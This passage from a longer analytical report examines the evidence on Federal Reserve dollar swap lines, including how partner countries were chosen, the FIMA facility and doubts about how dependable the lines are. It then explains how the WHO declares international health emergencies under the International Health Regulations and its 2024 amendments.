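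Early studies of the crisis years compared currencies with and without swap lines and found smaller gaps where the lines were in use. Choi and colleagues accept that result. Bahaj and Reis (2021), in *Central Bank Swap Lines*, call separating cause and effect in 2007–09 "hopeless" because the central banks kept changing the terms in response to the crisis. Their objection is convincing. They looked instead for episodes in which the lines changed for reasons unrelated to the gap.

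### The price cut of November 2011

On 30 November 2011, the central banks halved the margin on the swap lines to half a percentage point, which also halved the ceiling for sterling. Transcripts of the FOMC meeting contain no mention of the one-week gap that Bahaj and Reis study, and indicate that long negotiations with other central banks set the date. Some Federal Reserve governors had reservations about cutting to half a point, and the alternative discussed was three-quarters. Newspaper reports suggest that the cut surprised traders.

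Bahaj and Reis compared five currencies whose central banks had swap lines (the euro, pound, yen, Swiss franc and Canadian dollar) with five whose lines expired in 2010 (the Australian and New Zealand dollars and the Danish, Norwegian and Swedish crowns). Using about 288,000 price quotes, they measured how much the gap changed in each group between the week before the announcement and the days after the first cheaper dollars reached banks. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any event that changed the gap equally in both groups.

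The average gap fell by 0.28 percentage points relative to the currencies without lines. At the 90th percentile, where quotes were close to the old ceiling, it fell by 0.59 points. This fits the theory that a lower ceiling should affect the highest prices most. With only ten currencies, the estimates are imprecise. The standard error on the average fall is 0.11 points, which implies a plausible range of roughly 0.07 to 0.49.

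The timing also complicates the result, because the ECB announced a large programme of long-term loans to euro-area banks on 8 December, the first day of the "after" period. Bahaj and Reis repeated the test with a window ending on 7 December and found a fall of 0.23 points. The fall was 0.21 points when they left out the euro. When they compared only European currencies, the average effect shrank to 0.12 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, although the effect on the highest quotes remained.

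Gaps also rose during those weeks in the currencies without lines, which accounts for part of the measured difference. Bahaj and Reis attribute the rise to a shock that hit both groups, perhaps bad news about European banks, in which case the method handles it correctly. If the shock hit the currencies without lines harder, the estimate is too large. The rise had disappeared by January, and comparing November with January gives almost the same average, 0.29, but the margin of error includes zero.

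The 2011 announcement also extended the life of the lines, which might have reassured markets by itself. To check this, Bahaj and Reis examined three other dates on which the central banks extended the lines without changing the price. They found no similar effect, so the price change probably caused the effect seen in 2011.

They also tested whether cheaper emergency dollars made banks more willing to hold dollar assets, using 26 banks' trades in 790 corporate bonds. In the five days after the cut, banks with access to a line shifted towards dollar bonds by 4.8% of their usual five-day trading, though this result is significant only at the 10% level. The dollar bonds these banks traded most also rose in value, with yields falling by about 0.09 percentage points relative to similar bonds. Share prices are less informative. Foreign banks with American offices gained 2.7% more than their home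 markets would predict, but large banks of all kinds rose that week, so the effect of access to dollars cannot be separated from that of size.

### A test that did not need a crisis

Bahaj and Reis's cleaner evidence comes from 2016 to 2019, when markets were mostly calm. Banks in some countries must report the size of their balance sheets at the end of each quarter, and many reduce their lending just before that date, so the gap jumped at the end of most quarters. The swap lines offered dollars only once a week, on dates fixed months in advance.

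If the lines set a ceiling, the gap should rise above it between auctions and fall back below it when the next auction pays out. For the euro, Bahaj and Reis estimate that a gap above the ceiling had a close to zero chance of still being there after an auction paid out. The pound and the Swiss franc behaved similarly. The yen fitted the pattern less well, perhaps because the Bank of Japan's auctions take longer to settle.

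This design avoids the main problem with the crisis studies, since no official chose the auction dates in response to that quarter's prices. But it shows only that the lines can cap the price of one-week dollar loans for banks able to bid, not how much damage the lines would prevent in a panic.

Denmark offers a longer comparison, since its crown is tied to the euro but its swap line lapsed in February 2010. On 23 trading days between then and the end of 2015, excluding year ends, the Danish gap was above the ceiling that a line would have imposed. The euro's gap stayed below its own ceiling except around the end of 2011, when the ECB had paused its weekly auctions.

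### What the evidence from March 2020 can show

In 2020 the swap lines were again part of a larger rescue. On the day it cut their price, the Federal Reserve also cut its main interest rate to nearly zero and promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of bonds. In *The Federal Reserve's Coronavirus Crisis Actions, Explained (Part 3)*, a newsletter written a few weeks later, Tankus credits the announcements of 19 and 20 March with stabilising dollar markets and notes that the dollar then had its largest fall since 2009. The timing fits this explanation, but the other measures could also have stabilised the markets.

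Cetorelli and his colleagues tried to be more exact by separating the days when central banks announced a change from the days when dollars reached banks. For each announcement, they compared the gap with its average over the previous two days. The gap did not improve significantly more for currencies covered by an announcement of new or cheaper lines than for the others. When the central banks announced daily auctions, the gap for currencies with standing lines kept rising, but more slowly. Choi and colleagues warn that these comparisons cannot show what would have happened without the announcements.

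The results are stronger for the days when dollars arrived. After allowing for stock market volatility, Cetorelli and his colleagues found that payments from the daily auctions reduced the one-week gap for the currencies with standing lines, but did not significantly improve the three-month gap. The one-week result agrees with Bahaj and Reis's finding that, in calmer years, the ceiling held once an auction had paid out.

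In another New York Fed study, Linda Goldberg and Fabiola Ravazzolo tracked 21 currencies from January to June 2020. During the worst weeks the gap widened for all types of currency, but significantly less for those with swap lines. By June the average gaps had returned to their pre-pandemic levels. But the Federal Reserve did not choose its partners at random. The countries with lines have large, well-connected financial systems, and their currencies might have held up better than the others even without help. The other currencies improved later, after the Federal Reserve announced a programme on 31 March that let many more central banks borrow dollars overnight against US government bonds. By then the general panic was also easing.

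Nearly all of this research comes from people with ties to the central banks involved. Choi and colleagues work at the New York Fed, which operates the swap lines, and Bahaj is affiliated with the Bank of England, which draws on them. But their papers report weak results as well as strong ones, and outsiders can repeat the quarter-end test because it relies on market prices and a published calendar.

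Market participants told the New York Fed that banks at first kept much of the borrowed money as a precaution. The banks resumed lending dollars to smaller banks and other firms only after building up large balances. Insurers, investment funds and companies could not bid at the auctions, so they had to wait until the banks were willing to lend.

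## Who was refused dollars, and how dependable is the backstop?

A commercial bank can borrow the Federal Reserve's dollars only if its own central bank has a swap line, and most central banks do not. Fourteen had one in 2008. At least seven others asked for one and did not get it, according to Sahasrabuddhe's *Bankers’ Trust*, a book about personal relations among central bankers: those of Chile, the Dominican Republic, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Peru and Turkey.

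There may have been other refusals. The best record of the decisions is the transcript of the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on October 28-29, 2008* (2008). Richard Fisher, president of the Dallas Fed, asked who else had applied. Nathan Sheets, who ran the Federal Reserve's international finance division, answered, but the published version blacks out the names. Sheets added that the staff had done "everything we possibly can to discourage" such requests.

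### Where the committee drew the line

Ten of the fourteen partners were rich economies, and the FOMC approved the last of these, New Zealand, without discussion. The committee debated the other four, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore. Sheets recommended lines for them because they were large enough for their troubles to spread to the United States and elsewhere, their policies had been sound, and a dollar line could make a real difference to them. Brazil, Mexico and South Korea each had an annual output of around $1 trillion, and Singapore was a major financial centre.

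The four got stricter terms than the rich countries. Each could draw at most $5 billion of its $30 billion at a time, and the committee's foreign currency subcommittee had to approve every draw. They also had to announce their draws and explain how they had distributed the dollars. If one of them failed to repay, the New York Fed could take other assets the country kept there.

Gary Stern of the Minneapolis Fed asked why countries with large dollar reserves needed a swap line when they could use those reserves. The reason was largely the risk to American markets. Countries hold much of their reserves in US government bonds and in the bonds of the agencies that finance American mortgages. Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that forcing countries to sell agency bonds in large blocks would feed back into the US mortgage market.

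Iceland failed the test of whether a swap line would help. It asked for $1–2 billion, or 5–10% of its annual output, but its banks owed about $170 billion and had lost their lenders' confidence. Even $2 billion would have covered only about 1% of that debt.

India's output was above $1 trillion, and Sheets said it would be the next country for which anyone could make a case. But he said its financial system was less developed and less connected to the rest of the world than those of the four countries. He conceded that any cutoff would have "an element of arbitrariness".

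Several members worried less about these four countries than about adding others later. Charles Plosser, president of the Philadelphia Fed, called the plan "a very slippery slope" and voted for it reluctantly. Timothy Geithner, who then headed the New York Fed, would have let the subcommittee approve further countries because such decisions sometimes have to be made quickly. The committee decided instead that all its members must consider any new country.

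### Banks, diplomats or friends?

One explanation for the choice is that the Federal Reserve was protecting American banks. If a New York bank has lent heavily to borrowers in Seoul, it loses money when Seoul runs short of dollars. Sahasrabuddhe accepts that the exposure of US banks to a country is a key predictor of whether it got a line, but points to two exceptions. US banks were far more exposed to India, which did not get a line, than to several of the countries that did. New Zealand got one even though its banking ties with the United States were among the weakest of any applicant.

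These exceptions count against the narrow explanation that the Federal Reserve was protecting only banks' foreign loans. The discussion of mortgage bonds suggests that it was also protecting American markets and borrowers. This broader explanation fits the staff's reasons better, but it is harder to refute because trouble in almost any large economy could hurt American markets somehow.

Foreign policy may also explain the choice. Bernanke told the committee that he had spoken to Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, and that they agreed these were the right four countries both economically and diplomatically. Fisher, a former trade negotiator, mentioned a trade agreement Washington was trying to reach with South Korea. He supported Brazil's line because of the country's weight in Latin America, though he called it "the dodgiest of the lot". On the day of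 the announcement, Paulson (2008), in *Statement by U.S. Treasury Secretary Henry M. Paulson, Jr. on Federal Reserve*, presented it as a sign of international cooperation ahead of two meetings of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies.

However, India, Indonesia and Turkey also belonged to the G20, and Iceland and Turkey were NATO allies, so the Federal Reserve turned away some obvious candidates if its aim was to reward friends. Treasury and State Department officials also seem to have discouraged a longer list. They warned the staff that going beyond the four could bring a flood of requests and political pressure, but the transcript doesn't make clear whether they shaped the list or only endorsed it. Plosser disliked consulting them at all.

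Sahasrabuddhe's own explanation is personal trust. She interviewed Bernanke and several of his counterparts, who told her that governors usually arranged the lines by phone or email before their institutions formally agreed. Former Federal Reserve officials described friendships with Guillermo Ortiz, the governor of Mexico's central bank, who had visited to make his case. "That's what you get when you go to dinner parties," one said when asked why colleagues wanted to spare Mexico the embarrassment of going to the IMF.

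Davíð Oddsson, Iceland's central bank governor and a former prime minister, had lost the trust of his European counterparts. Duvvuri Subbarao, who had moved from India's finance ministry to its central bank in September 2008, barely knew the Americans.

Friendships between central bankers may explain why the first lines came together quickly, but they explain less well who got one. Central bankers form these friendships at meetings where most of the invitations go to the big financial centres, so with only 21 countries to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of friendship from that of financial weight. People who built their careers on such relationships may also overrate them. Sahasrabuddhe also misreports one piece of the evidence, a remark by Fisher that he presents as saying it would be an insult to deny the four countries a line. In the transcript, Fisher is objecting to a suggestion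 by Jeffrey Lacker of the Richmond Fed that the four countries should put up US government bonds as collateral.

The economic criteria explain most of the list, but they don't fully explain why Brazil got a line and India did not, since Brazil had higher inflation and a central bank without formal independence. A former Federal Reserve staff member who had helped run the lines told Sahasrabuddhe they didn't know why Brazil got one.

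### What the refused countries did

Iceland turned to the IMF after its three largest banks collapsed in October 2008, and the government signed an agreement with the fund on 24 October. Sweden's central bank let Iceland draw on a separate line only after the agreement, because the IMF would then be monitoring how the country used the money.

India turned to Japan. Subbarao was on good terms with Masaaki Shirakawa, governor of the Bank of Japan, and the two central banks arranged a dollar swap. The Bank of Japan also provided dollar swaps to Indonesia. Countries in central and eastern Europe looked to the ECB, which let Hungary borrow up to €5 billion against euro bonds. That helped with debts in euros, but the ECB could not create the dollars that some of these countries' banks also owed.

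The main alternative the Federal Reserve had in mind was a new IMF facility offering quick loans with few conditions to well-run countries. Bernanke and the IMF's head, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, agreed to announce it together with the four swap lines. Sheets argued that the lines would help other countries by leaving more IMF money for them, because the IMF could lend about $250 billion in total and the four countries alone might need $120 billion. Geithner expected the facility to carry little stigma, but no country borrowed from it, and the IMF replaced it in March 2009.

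Some countries also belong to regional pools, whose members promise to lend to one another. Southeast Asian states, China, Japan and South Korea have one called the Chiang Mai Initiative, but no member drew on it in 2008 or 2020. China's central bank began building its own swap network in 2009. Central Banking's *Swap lines with PBoC outnumber those with ECB by factor of three* (2026) reports on a survey of central banks' reserves in which one respondent complained of limited access to dollar swaps. The number of lines is a poor guide to their value in a dollar shortage, because a Chinese line normally supplies renminbi, and a bank that owes dollars must still find someone willing to exchange the renminbi for dollars.

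### The 2020 facility for countries with US Treasury securities

During the October 2008 debate, Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, proposed a way to avoid choosing between countries. The Federal Reserve could lend to any central bank that pledged the US government bonds it kept in New York as collateral. A country without enough bonds would go to the IMF.

The Federal Reserve did something close to this on 31 March 2020, when it set up a facility for Foreign and International Monetary Authorities (FIMA), mainly foreign central banks with accounts at the New York Fed. A central bank sells Treasury securities to the Federal Reserve and agrees to buy them back the next day, which amounts to an overnight loan that it can renew. The terms, which Choi and colleagues describe, differ from those of a swap line in several ways.

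| | Swap line (2020) | FIMA facility |
|---|---|---|
| Who can borrow | 14 chosen central banks | Most account holders at the New York Fed, if the Federal Reserve approves their application |
| What they hand over | Their own currency | US Treasury securities |
| Most they can borrow | No fixed limit for five; $30 billion or $60 billion for nine | The value of the Treasuries they keep in New York, or a lower limit set for each borrower |
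| Length of loan | Up to 88 days | Overnight, renewable |

Suppose a central bank keeps $3 billion of Treasuries in New York and its commercial banks need $5 billion. Through the FIMA facility it can raise a little under $3 billion, because the Federal Reserve lends slightly less than the securities are worth, and it must find the rest elsewhere. A country with no Treasuries in New York could borrow nothing through the facility. With a $30 billion swap line, the central bank could borrow the full $5 billion and keep its Treasuries free for another use.

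The facility gives even a country with plenty of Treasuries few dollars that it could not have raised by selling them. It does spare the country from selling in a falling market, but this benefit is larger for countries that already have more reserves. Poor countries with small reserves are the least likely to have Treasuries to spare and the most likely to run out of dollars.

The United States benefits too. Foreign governments and central banks cut their Treasury holdings by nearly $150 billion in March 2020 and another $70 billion in April, which worsened the disorder in the market where the US government borrows. Choi and colleagues list support for that market as an aim of the FIMA facility, but not of the swap lines. They think the facility probably encouraged foreign central banks to return to Treasuries in April, though those banks hardly used it. A facility can reassure central banks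 without being used, but the market was also recovering for other reasons.

The Federal Reserve made the FIMA facility permanent in July 2021. The nine temporary swap lines were due to expire that December. After that, their holders could use the FIMA facility but could only hope for another swap line in the next crisis.

### Can partners count on the lines?

Countries that have had a line before have fairly good reason to expect another. In 2009 Sheets told the FOMC that a country whose line had lapsed could reasonably expect a new one if trouble returned within a year or two, but that this expectation would be weaker after eight or ten. The next global panic came more than a decade later, and all nine former partners without a standing line got a new one, while none of the seven refused countries got a line.

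In 2009 the committee debated which countries should have permanent lines. Sheets wanted a small set that might include Canada and Mexico. Rosengren and Janet Yellen, then president of the San Francisco Fed, wanted a larger one because they worried about how countries such as South Korea would interpret being left out. James Bullard of the St. Louis Fed imagined Asian governments seeing an "old club" that admitted little Switzerland but not them. By 2013, when the FOMC made five lines permanent, Sheets had left the Federal Reserve and Mexico was no longer under discussion.

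The doubts now extend to members of that group. Calea Europeană's *BCE vrea să faciliteze accesul băncilor centrale din afara zonei euro* relays a Reuters report that central bank officials and investors are considering whether the Federal Reserve might restrict its lines. The contracts would allow it, since either side can decline a draw. The Federal Reserve could also make the lines less useful without cancelling them, by raising the price, shortening the loans or taking longer to approve draws.

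The clearest sign of a more political approach came from the Treasury, which is part of the president's administration and has its own money for currency operations. In October 2025 it agreed a $20 billion swap with Argentina, shortly before elections important to the country's president, Javier Milei. President Trump said publicly that the United States would not be generous if Milei lost. Mint's *Exorbitant privilege*, an opinion column, notes that Argentina has a history of default and that Milei shares much of Trump's politics. It argues that the administration is exploiting a "grey area" between the Treasury, which usually leads on international economic policy, and the Federal Reserve.

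The Argentine swap shows how an administration may choose whom to help when the decision is its own, but it isn't evidence that the Federal Reserve has begun to choose in the same way. In April 2026, Fed staff still favoured keeping all five standing lines. However, Kevin Warsh has said the Fed will work with the administration on international finance, which gives foreign central banks a reason to ask how far that cooperation would go in a crisis.

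The United States still seems unlikely to refuse outright to lend to the ECB or the Bank of Japan during a panic, because doing so would hurt its own economy. Foreign banks would cut their lending to American companies, as they might have done in March 2020 without help from their parent banks, and foreign investors would sell American securities for cash. But even a threat to withhold the lines could do damage, because lenders who thought euro-area banks might lose their backstop would have reason to pull their dollars out early.

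The ECB is responding by offering more euros. Its president, Christine Lagarde, said its swap lines would become more accessible to other countries, according to Mediafax's *BCE vrea să facă mai accesibile liniile de swap în euro*. *ECB to review swap line framework over coming months* (Koroes, 2026) reports that a review of the lines is under way and that an ECB official is "well aware" of the link between such lines and wider use of the euro. More than 30 countries have shown interest in EUREP, an ECB facility that lets central banks outside the euro area borrow euros.

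EUREP has the same limitation as the FIMA facility. It accepts only euro-denominated collateral, so a central bank that holds few euro assets can borrow little. It also doesn't provide dollars, so a German bank with a dollar loan to repay next week would be no better off if Indonesia could borrow euros. The plan could reduce Europe's dependence on the Federal Reserve only if companies and banks moved their trade and borrowing into euros, which would take years.

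### The case for discretion and the case against it

Wang (2026) writes in *The Federal Reserve as the World's Unofficial Central Bank* that the Federal Reserve has "quietly become the world's de facto central bank". Nobody outside the United States appointed it or can remove its officials. Geithner told the FOMC in 2008 that issuing the world's reserve currency "comes with some burdens", but he described helping other countries as being in America's interest, not as an obligation.

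Its defenders can point out that one committee with wide discretion acts quickly, and that choosing reliable partners has kept the lending safe. A swap line comes with few conditions on a country's economic policy, whereas the IMF can lend to a government in serious trouble because it can demand changes in return, as it did in Iceland. The Federal Reserve has neither the staff nor the mandate to supervise foreign governments, so it has to be careful about which ones it trusts. Every borrower repaid in full after 2008. If the Federal Reserve had lent to Iceland and lost a few billion dollars, Congress might have become less tolerant of the other swap lines.

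But because of the same caution, help went to countries that could manage without it. None of the four emerging economies had immediate plans to draw when the committee voted, and Ortiz said Mexico would use its own reserves as its first, second and third lines of defence. Iceland, by contrast, needed dollars at once. The requirement that a country be large also rules out small, poor states, however well they run their economies. This follows from the Federal Reserve's duty to the American economy, which a collapse in a small country rarely threatens. But it means that the world's main source of emergency dollars is not designed for the countries with the fewest alternatives.

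Exclusion can also make things worse for a country. The Federal Reserve (2008) said publicly that its lines were for "fundamentally sound and well managed economies", so investors could infer that the countries left out were weaker. Rosengren raised the risk of stigma before the vote. Sheets replied that the list only confirmed what markets already believed about the largest emerging economies. That is plausible when Brazil is compared with a much smaller country, but less convincing for India, which was a borderline case.

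A refused country has no appeal and no right to an explanation. One central banker told Sahasrabuddhe that the memoir of Subbarao, India's former central bank governor, hints at his frustration that he never got a clear reason. Indonesian officials said that Geithner told them to get their house in order first. Richmond Fed president Lacker asked what Fed chair Bernanke should say if Congress wanted to know the principles behind the Fed's choice of countries, a question no foreign legislature could have put to him.

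A published rule would at least give refused countries a basis for challenging the decision. It would also limit the Federal Reserve's discretion, perhaps committing it to lend to a government that met the criteria on paper but had lost the Federal Reserve's trust. The FIMA facility is closer to a rule, since any central bank with an account can apply and access then depends mostly on the Treasuries it holds, but the Federal Reserve still approves each applicant and sets its limit.

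Perry's proposal to give the Treasury a veto would make elected politicians answerable for the choice of partners, but only to American voters. Foreign governments already worried about the Argentine swap would worry more, because the Treasury, which arranged it, could then block their own swap lines.

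## How does the WHO declare an international emergency, and what does the declaration do?

The International Health Regulations (IHR) legally require a government to report an outbreak, even though it may lose tourists and trade by doing so. WHO members adopted the present system in 2005, two years after the SARS epidemic, and amended it in 2024. The amended articles appear in English in *Statuut van de Wereldgezondheidsorganisatie*, a notice in the Dutch government's gazette (Officiële bekendmakingen).

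### From an outbreak to a notification

Under Article 6, a state must assess health events on its territory using a decision instrument, a flow chart in Annex 2 of the regulations. According to WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*, states must always report smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. For everything else, officials answer four questions and must notify the WHO if at least two answers are yes.

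Suppose 40 people in a river town catch cholera and one dies. The country has not had a case for 30 years, and the river flows into a neighbouring state. In another country, 40 people catch cholera in a remote inland district that has an outbreak every rainy season.

| Question in Annex 2 | River town | Inland district |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact on public health serious? | Probably not, since the hospital can cope | Probably not |
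| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes | No |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Yes, down the river | No |
| Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? | Perhaps, if neighbours ban the town's fish | No |
| Must the state notify? | Yes | No |

The number of patients is the same, so the result depends on the setting and the officials' judgement. A health ministry that wanted to avoid notifying could argue that the cases all came from one contaminated well and that the river posed no danger, which would leave only one yes. A ministry that is unsure can consult the WHO under Article 8 without formally notifying it.

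The state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of completing its assessment, however long ago the first patient fell ill. Under another annex, national authorities should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. But if a provincial office delays passing on a report for two weeks, the national government can still meet the 24-hour deadline. After notifying, the state must keep sending the WHO case counts, laboratory results and details of the measures it has taken.

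The WHO also collects information from news reports, doctors and other governments, so it does not have to wait for a notification. Under Article 10, it must ask the state concerned to verify any report of a possible international emergency. The state has 24 hours to reply and supply whatever information it has. The WHO can offer to help assess the outbreak, but its staff cannot enter the country without permission. If the government refuses the offer and the risk is large enough, the WHO can share what it knows with other states.

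Under Article 11, the WHO may not circulate a government's report generally to other states without that government's agreement until one of several conditions is met, such as the Director-General declaring an emergency, the WHO confirming that the disease has crossed a border, or the affected state lacking the capacity to contain it. The WHO must also consult that state about its intention to share the information. Governments are more likely to report early if they don't expect to see their report in the news the next day, but a neighbouring country may lose days in which it could have prepared.

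### Who decides

The regulations define a Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases or deaths. When Tedros, the Director-General, declared an Ebola emergency on 17 May 2026, laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in Ituri, the eastern province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo where most of the illness was. *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DR Congo, Uganda a global health emergency* (Belge, 2026) reports that there were also 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and that the virus had reached Kampala, the Ugandan capital. The evidence of spread to a second country mattered more to the decision than the number of confirmed cases.

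Before declaring an emergency, the Director-General must consult the affected state. WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) gives the two sides 48 hours to agree on whether the event qualifies. If they don't agree, the Emergency Committee procedure applies, so the affected state cannot veto a declaration.

The Emergency Committee is a group of outside experts whom the Director-General picks from a standing roster, according to the disease and the circumstances. They can meet by video. The Director-General gives them the evidence and any recommendations he proposes. The affected state may present its case but may not ask to postpone the meeting. The committee then advises on whether the event is a PHEIC and what the WHO should recommend.

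The committee only advises, and the Director-General makes the final decision under Article 49. Article 12 lists what he must consider, including the committee's advice, information from the affected state, the scientific evidence and the risk of interference with international traffic. He can overrule the committee or act when its members are divided, as he did over mpox in 2022. He must send the committee's views and membership to all states and later publish them, so governments can see when he has departed from its advice.

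One official can therefore declare a global emergency without a vote by governments, a formal procedure at least as quick as the Federal Reserve's. But he needs good information from the affected state, and his decision does not itself make hospital beds or vaccines available.

### What a declaration triggers

After declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations under Article 15. They expire after three months, but he can extend them for up to three months at a time. They can cover travellers, goods and medical supplies, and under Article 17 he must consider whether less restrictive measures would protect health equally well.

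The Ebola recommendations of May 2026 show the usual range of advice. Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026) reports that the WHO asked the two countries to strengthen testing, set up treatment centres and screen people leaving affected areas. It asked their neighbours to prepare laboratories and rapid response teams. It advised all countries against closing borders, partly because people would then use informal crossings that are harder to monitor. By August, according to the WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the Director-General was giving separate advice to groups of states according to the risk each faced.

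Because this advice isn't binding, a government can also take stricter measures than the WHO recommends. Article 43 allows this if the measures have a scientific basis and no less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. A government that refuses entry to travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must tell the WHO within 48 hours and explain why, unless a recommendation already covers the measure. The WHO may ask it to reconsider. A country that loses trade as a result can request consultations, but no court can order the government to reopen its border.

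These duties could still have some effect on governments' decisions. A health minister who opposes a border closure can cite the WHO's advice in cabinet, and a minister who wants one has to give a reason. Declarations also attract attention from donors and journalists, although this effect is hard to measure because the outbreaks that become PHEICs are alarming anyway.

A declaration gives the WHO no right to inspect laboratories or hospitals, or to take a country's surplus medicines. Article 13 requires the Director-General to work to remove barriers to poorer countries' access to vaccines, tests and treatments. States undertake to help "subject to applicable law and available resources", which leaves a government free to serve its own population first. In May 2026 there was also no approved vaccine to redistribute for Bundibugyo virus, the type of Ebola virus behind the outbreak.

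By November, six months later, the outbreak had grown to more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths across eight Congolese provinces (WHO, 2026). Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July, according to the August meeting report, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (WHO, 2026). Uganda had started with a few cases in travellers, while the virus was already spreading widely in eastern Congo, where armed conflict makes it dangerous for health workers to reach patients. The same declaration covered both countries, so the contrast shows how much depends on local conditions that a declaration can't change. It doesn't show that the declaration was useless, since nobody knows how many people would have died without it. When the WHO (2026) updated its recommendations on 27 November, it called for better security, but it has no troops to provide it.

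### The WHO's emergency money

The WHO keeps money for outbreaks in its Contingency Fund for Emergencies, which it set up in 2015 after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The fund's target size is $100 million, but the balance is often lower because the fund relies on donors to refill it. The WHO can release up to $500,000 within 24 hours without first declaring a PHEIC.

If the fund were full and the WHO spent all of it on the Ebola epidemic in Congo, it would provide about $9,000 for each reported case. The peak use of the swap lines in 2020 was about 4,500 times the fund's target. That comparison is a little unfair to the WHO, because central banks returned the dollars within months, whereas the WHO doesn't get back what it spends on nurses and protective clothing. The fund can therefore pay for the first weeks of a response but not for a long one, and the WHO then has to appeal to governments,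 which have no obligation to give.

The Coordinating Financial Mechanism, created by the 2024 amendments, is mainly meant to help countries build laboratories and surveillance systems before an emergency, rather than to serve as a second emergency fund. Under Article 44 bis, its tasks include identifying gaps in funding, telling states what money is available and helping them apply for it.

### What changed in 2024

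The COVID-19 pandemic prompted the amendments. Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, writes that the United States started the process. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's member states, adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, and they took effect in most countries on 19 September 2025.

The best-known change is a new category called a "pandemic emergency". The Director-General can declare one if a PHEIC involves a communicable disease and meets all four of these conditions:

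- It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, fair and closely coordinated international action that involves the whole of government and society.

High risk is enough to meet the first three criteria, so the Director-General does not have to wait for hospitals to fill up. In May 2026 he decided that the Ebola outbreak was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. The outbreak had reached two countries, and Ebola spreads mainly through direct contact with the bodily fluids of people who are ill or have died, so a worldwide epidemic was unlikely.

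The new level adds little to the WHO's powers. The regulations repeatedly use the phrase "public health emergency of international concern, including a pandemic emergency", so the same procedure and the same non-binding recommendations apply at both levels. The new level is useful as a clearer warning, since a government that has seen several PHEICs may not treat another one as urgent. But governments may start to wait for the higher level and take an ordinary PHEIC less seriously than before.

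Other amendments deal with administration and fairness. Each state must have a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. A new committee of all the parties, which Article 54 bis describes as "non-punitive", will meet at least every two years to help them carry out their duties. Munoz Tellez concludes that the WHO gains no new powers and that the main difficulty will be putting the amendments into practice.

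### The states that said no

Changes to the regulations take effect automatically for any state that does not reject them by a deadline, so they do not need to wait for dozens of parliaments to ratify them. The United States formally rejected the 2024 amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. Italy and Israel also announced that they were rejecting them.

The amendments do not let the WHO order lockdowns or travel restrictions. The amended text still defines the WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice, and Article 3 still recognises the sovereign right of states to make their own health laws. In a press release from its health department (HHS), *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), the US objected that the amendments would give the WHO these powers. Lawrence Gostin, a law professor who helped draft the regulations, called the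 American claims falsehoods in a post that appears in Health Policy Watch's *US rejection of international rules on health threats is based on inaccuracies* (2025).

The rejection, which came after a change of administration, reversed the earlier US position. *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024) recounts that the United States and forty other WHO members first proposed revisions more than two years before the Assembly approved the final version, which the United States endorsed.

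A few states, including the Netherlands, had longer to decide because they had rejected the 2022 amendments and so kept the older, slower timetable. The 2024 amendments were due to take effect in the Netherlands on 19 September 2026 unless its government rejected them by 19 March. Countries were therefore following different versions of the regulations for a time, and those that did not accept the amendments may permanently follow a different version from those that did.

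The United States has also left the WHO. President Trump began the 12-month withdrawal when he took office in January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (Aboulenein, 2025) describes the United States as by far the organisation's largest financial backer. The loss of its money affects laboratories and outbreak teams in countries that had no part in the dispute.

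It is less clear whether leaving the WHO ended American duties under the regulations. States can be parties without being members, as the Holy See and Liechtenstein are. The health department seems to have assumed that the United States would remain a party, since it warned in a press release that the amendments would become binding "regardless of the United States' withdrawal" unless Washington rejected them. If the United States is still a party, it must notify the WHO of a dangerous outbreak under the older version of the regulations. But it has less reason to meet the 24-hour deadline now that it has left the organisation and stopped paying for it.

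### The Pandemic Agreement

The regulations deal mostly with warnings and advice. The WHO's members also negotiated a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, on preventing pandemics and sharing the means to fight them. The World Health Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO. Unlike the amendments, it will bind only the states that ratify it. It will not bind the United States, which left the negotiations after Trump began withdrawing the country from the WHO.

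Countries cannot ratify the agreement yet because they have not finished its annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). Under this system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for fairer access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Participating manufacturers would aim to allocate 20% of their pandemic products to the WHO for distribution.

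Poorer countries want this exchange because of past experience. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories, arguing that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. Richer countries also have a reason to want a deal, because a country that withholds samples delays everyone's vaccine.

WHO member states disagree about how firm the promise of vaccines should be. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want researchers to be able to use genetic sequences anonymously. Without a record of who downloaded a sequence, nobody can hold a company to its promise to share vaccines. The argument for open access is that scientists work faster when they don't have to register or sign a contract first, and a few days can matter in a pandemic. A contract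 that took effect only when a company sold a product might satisfy both sides, but the WHO would still need some way to trace the product back to the sequence.

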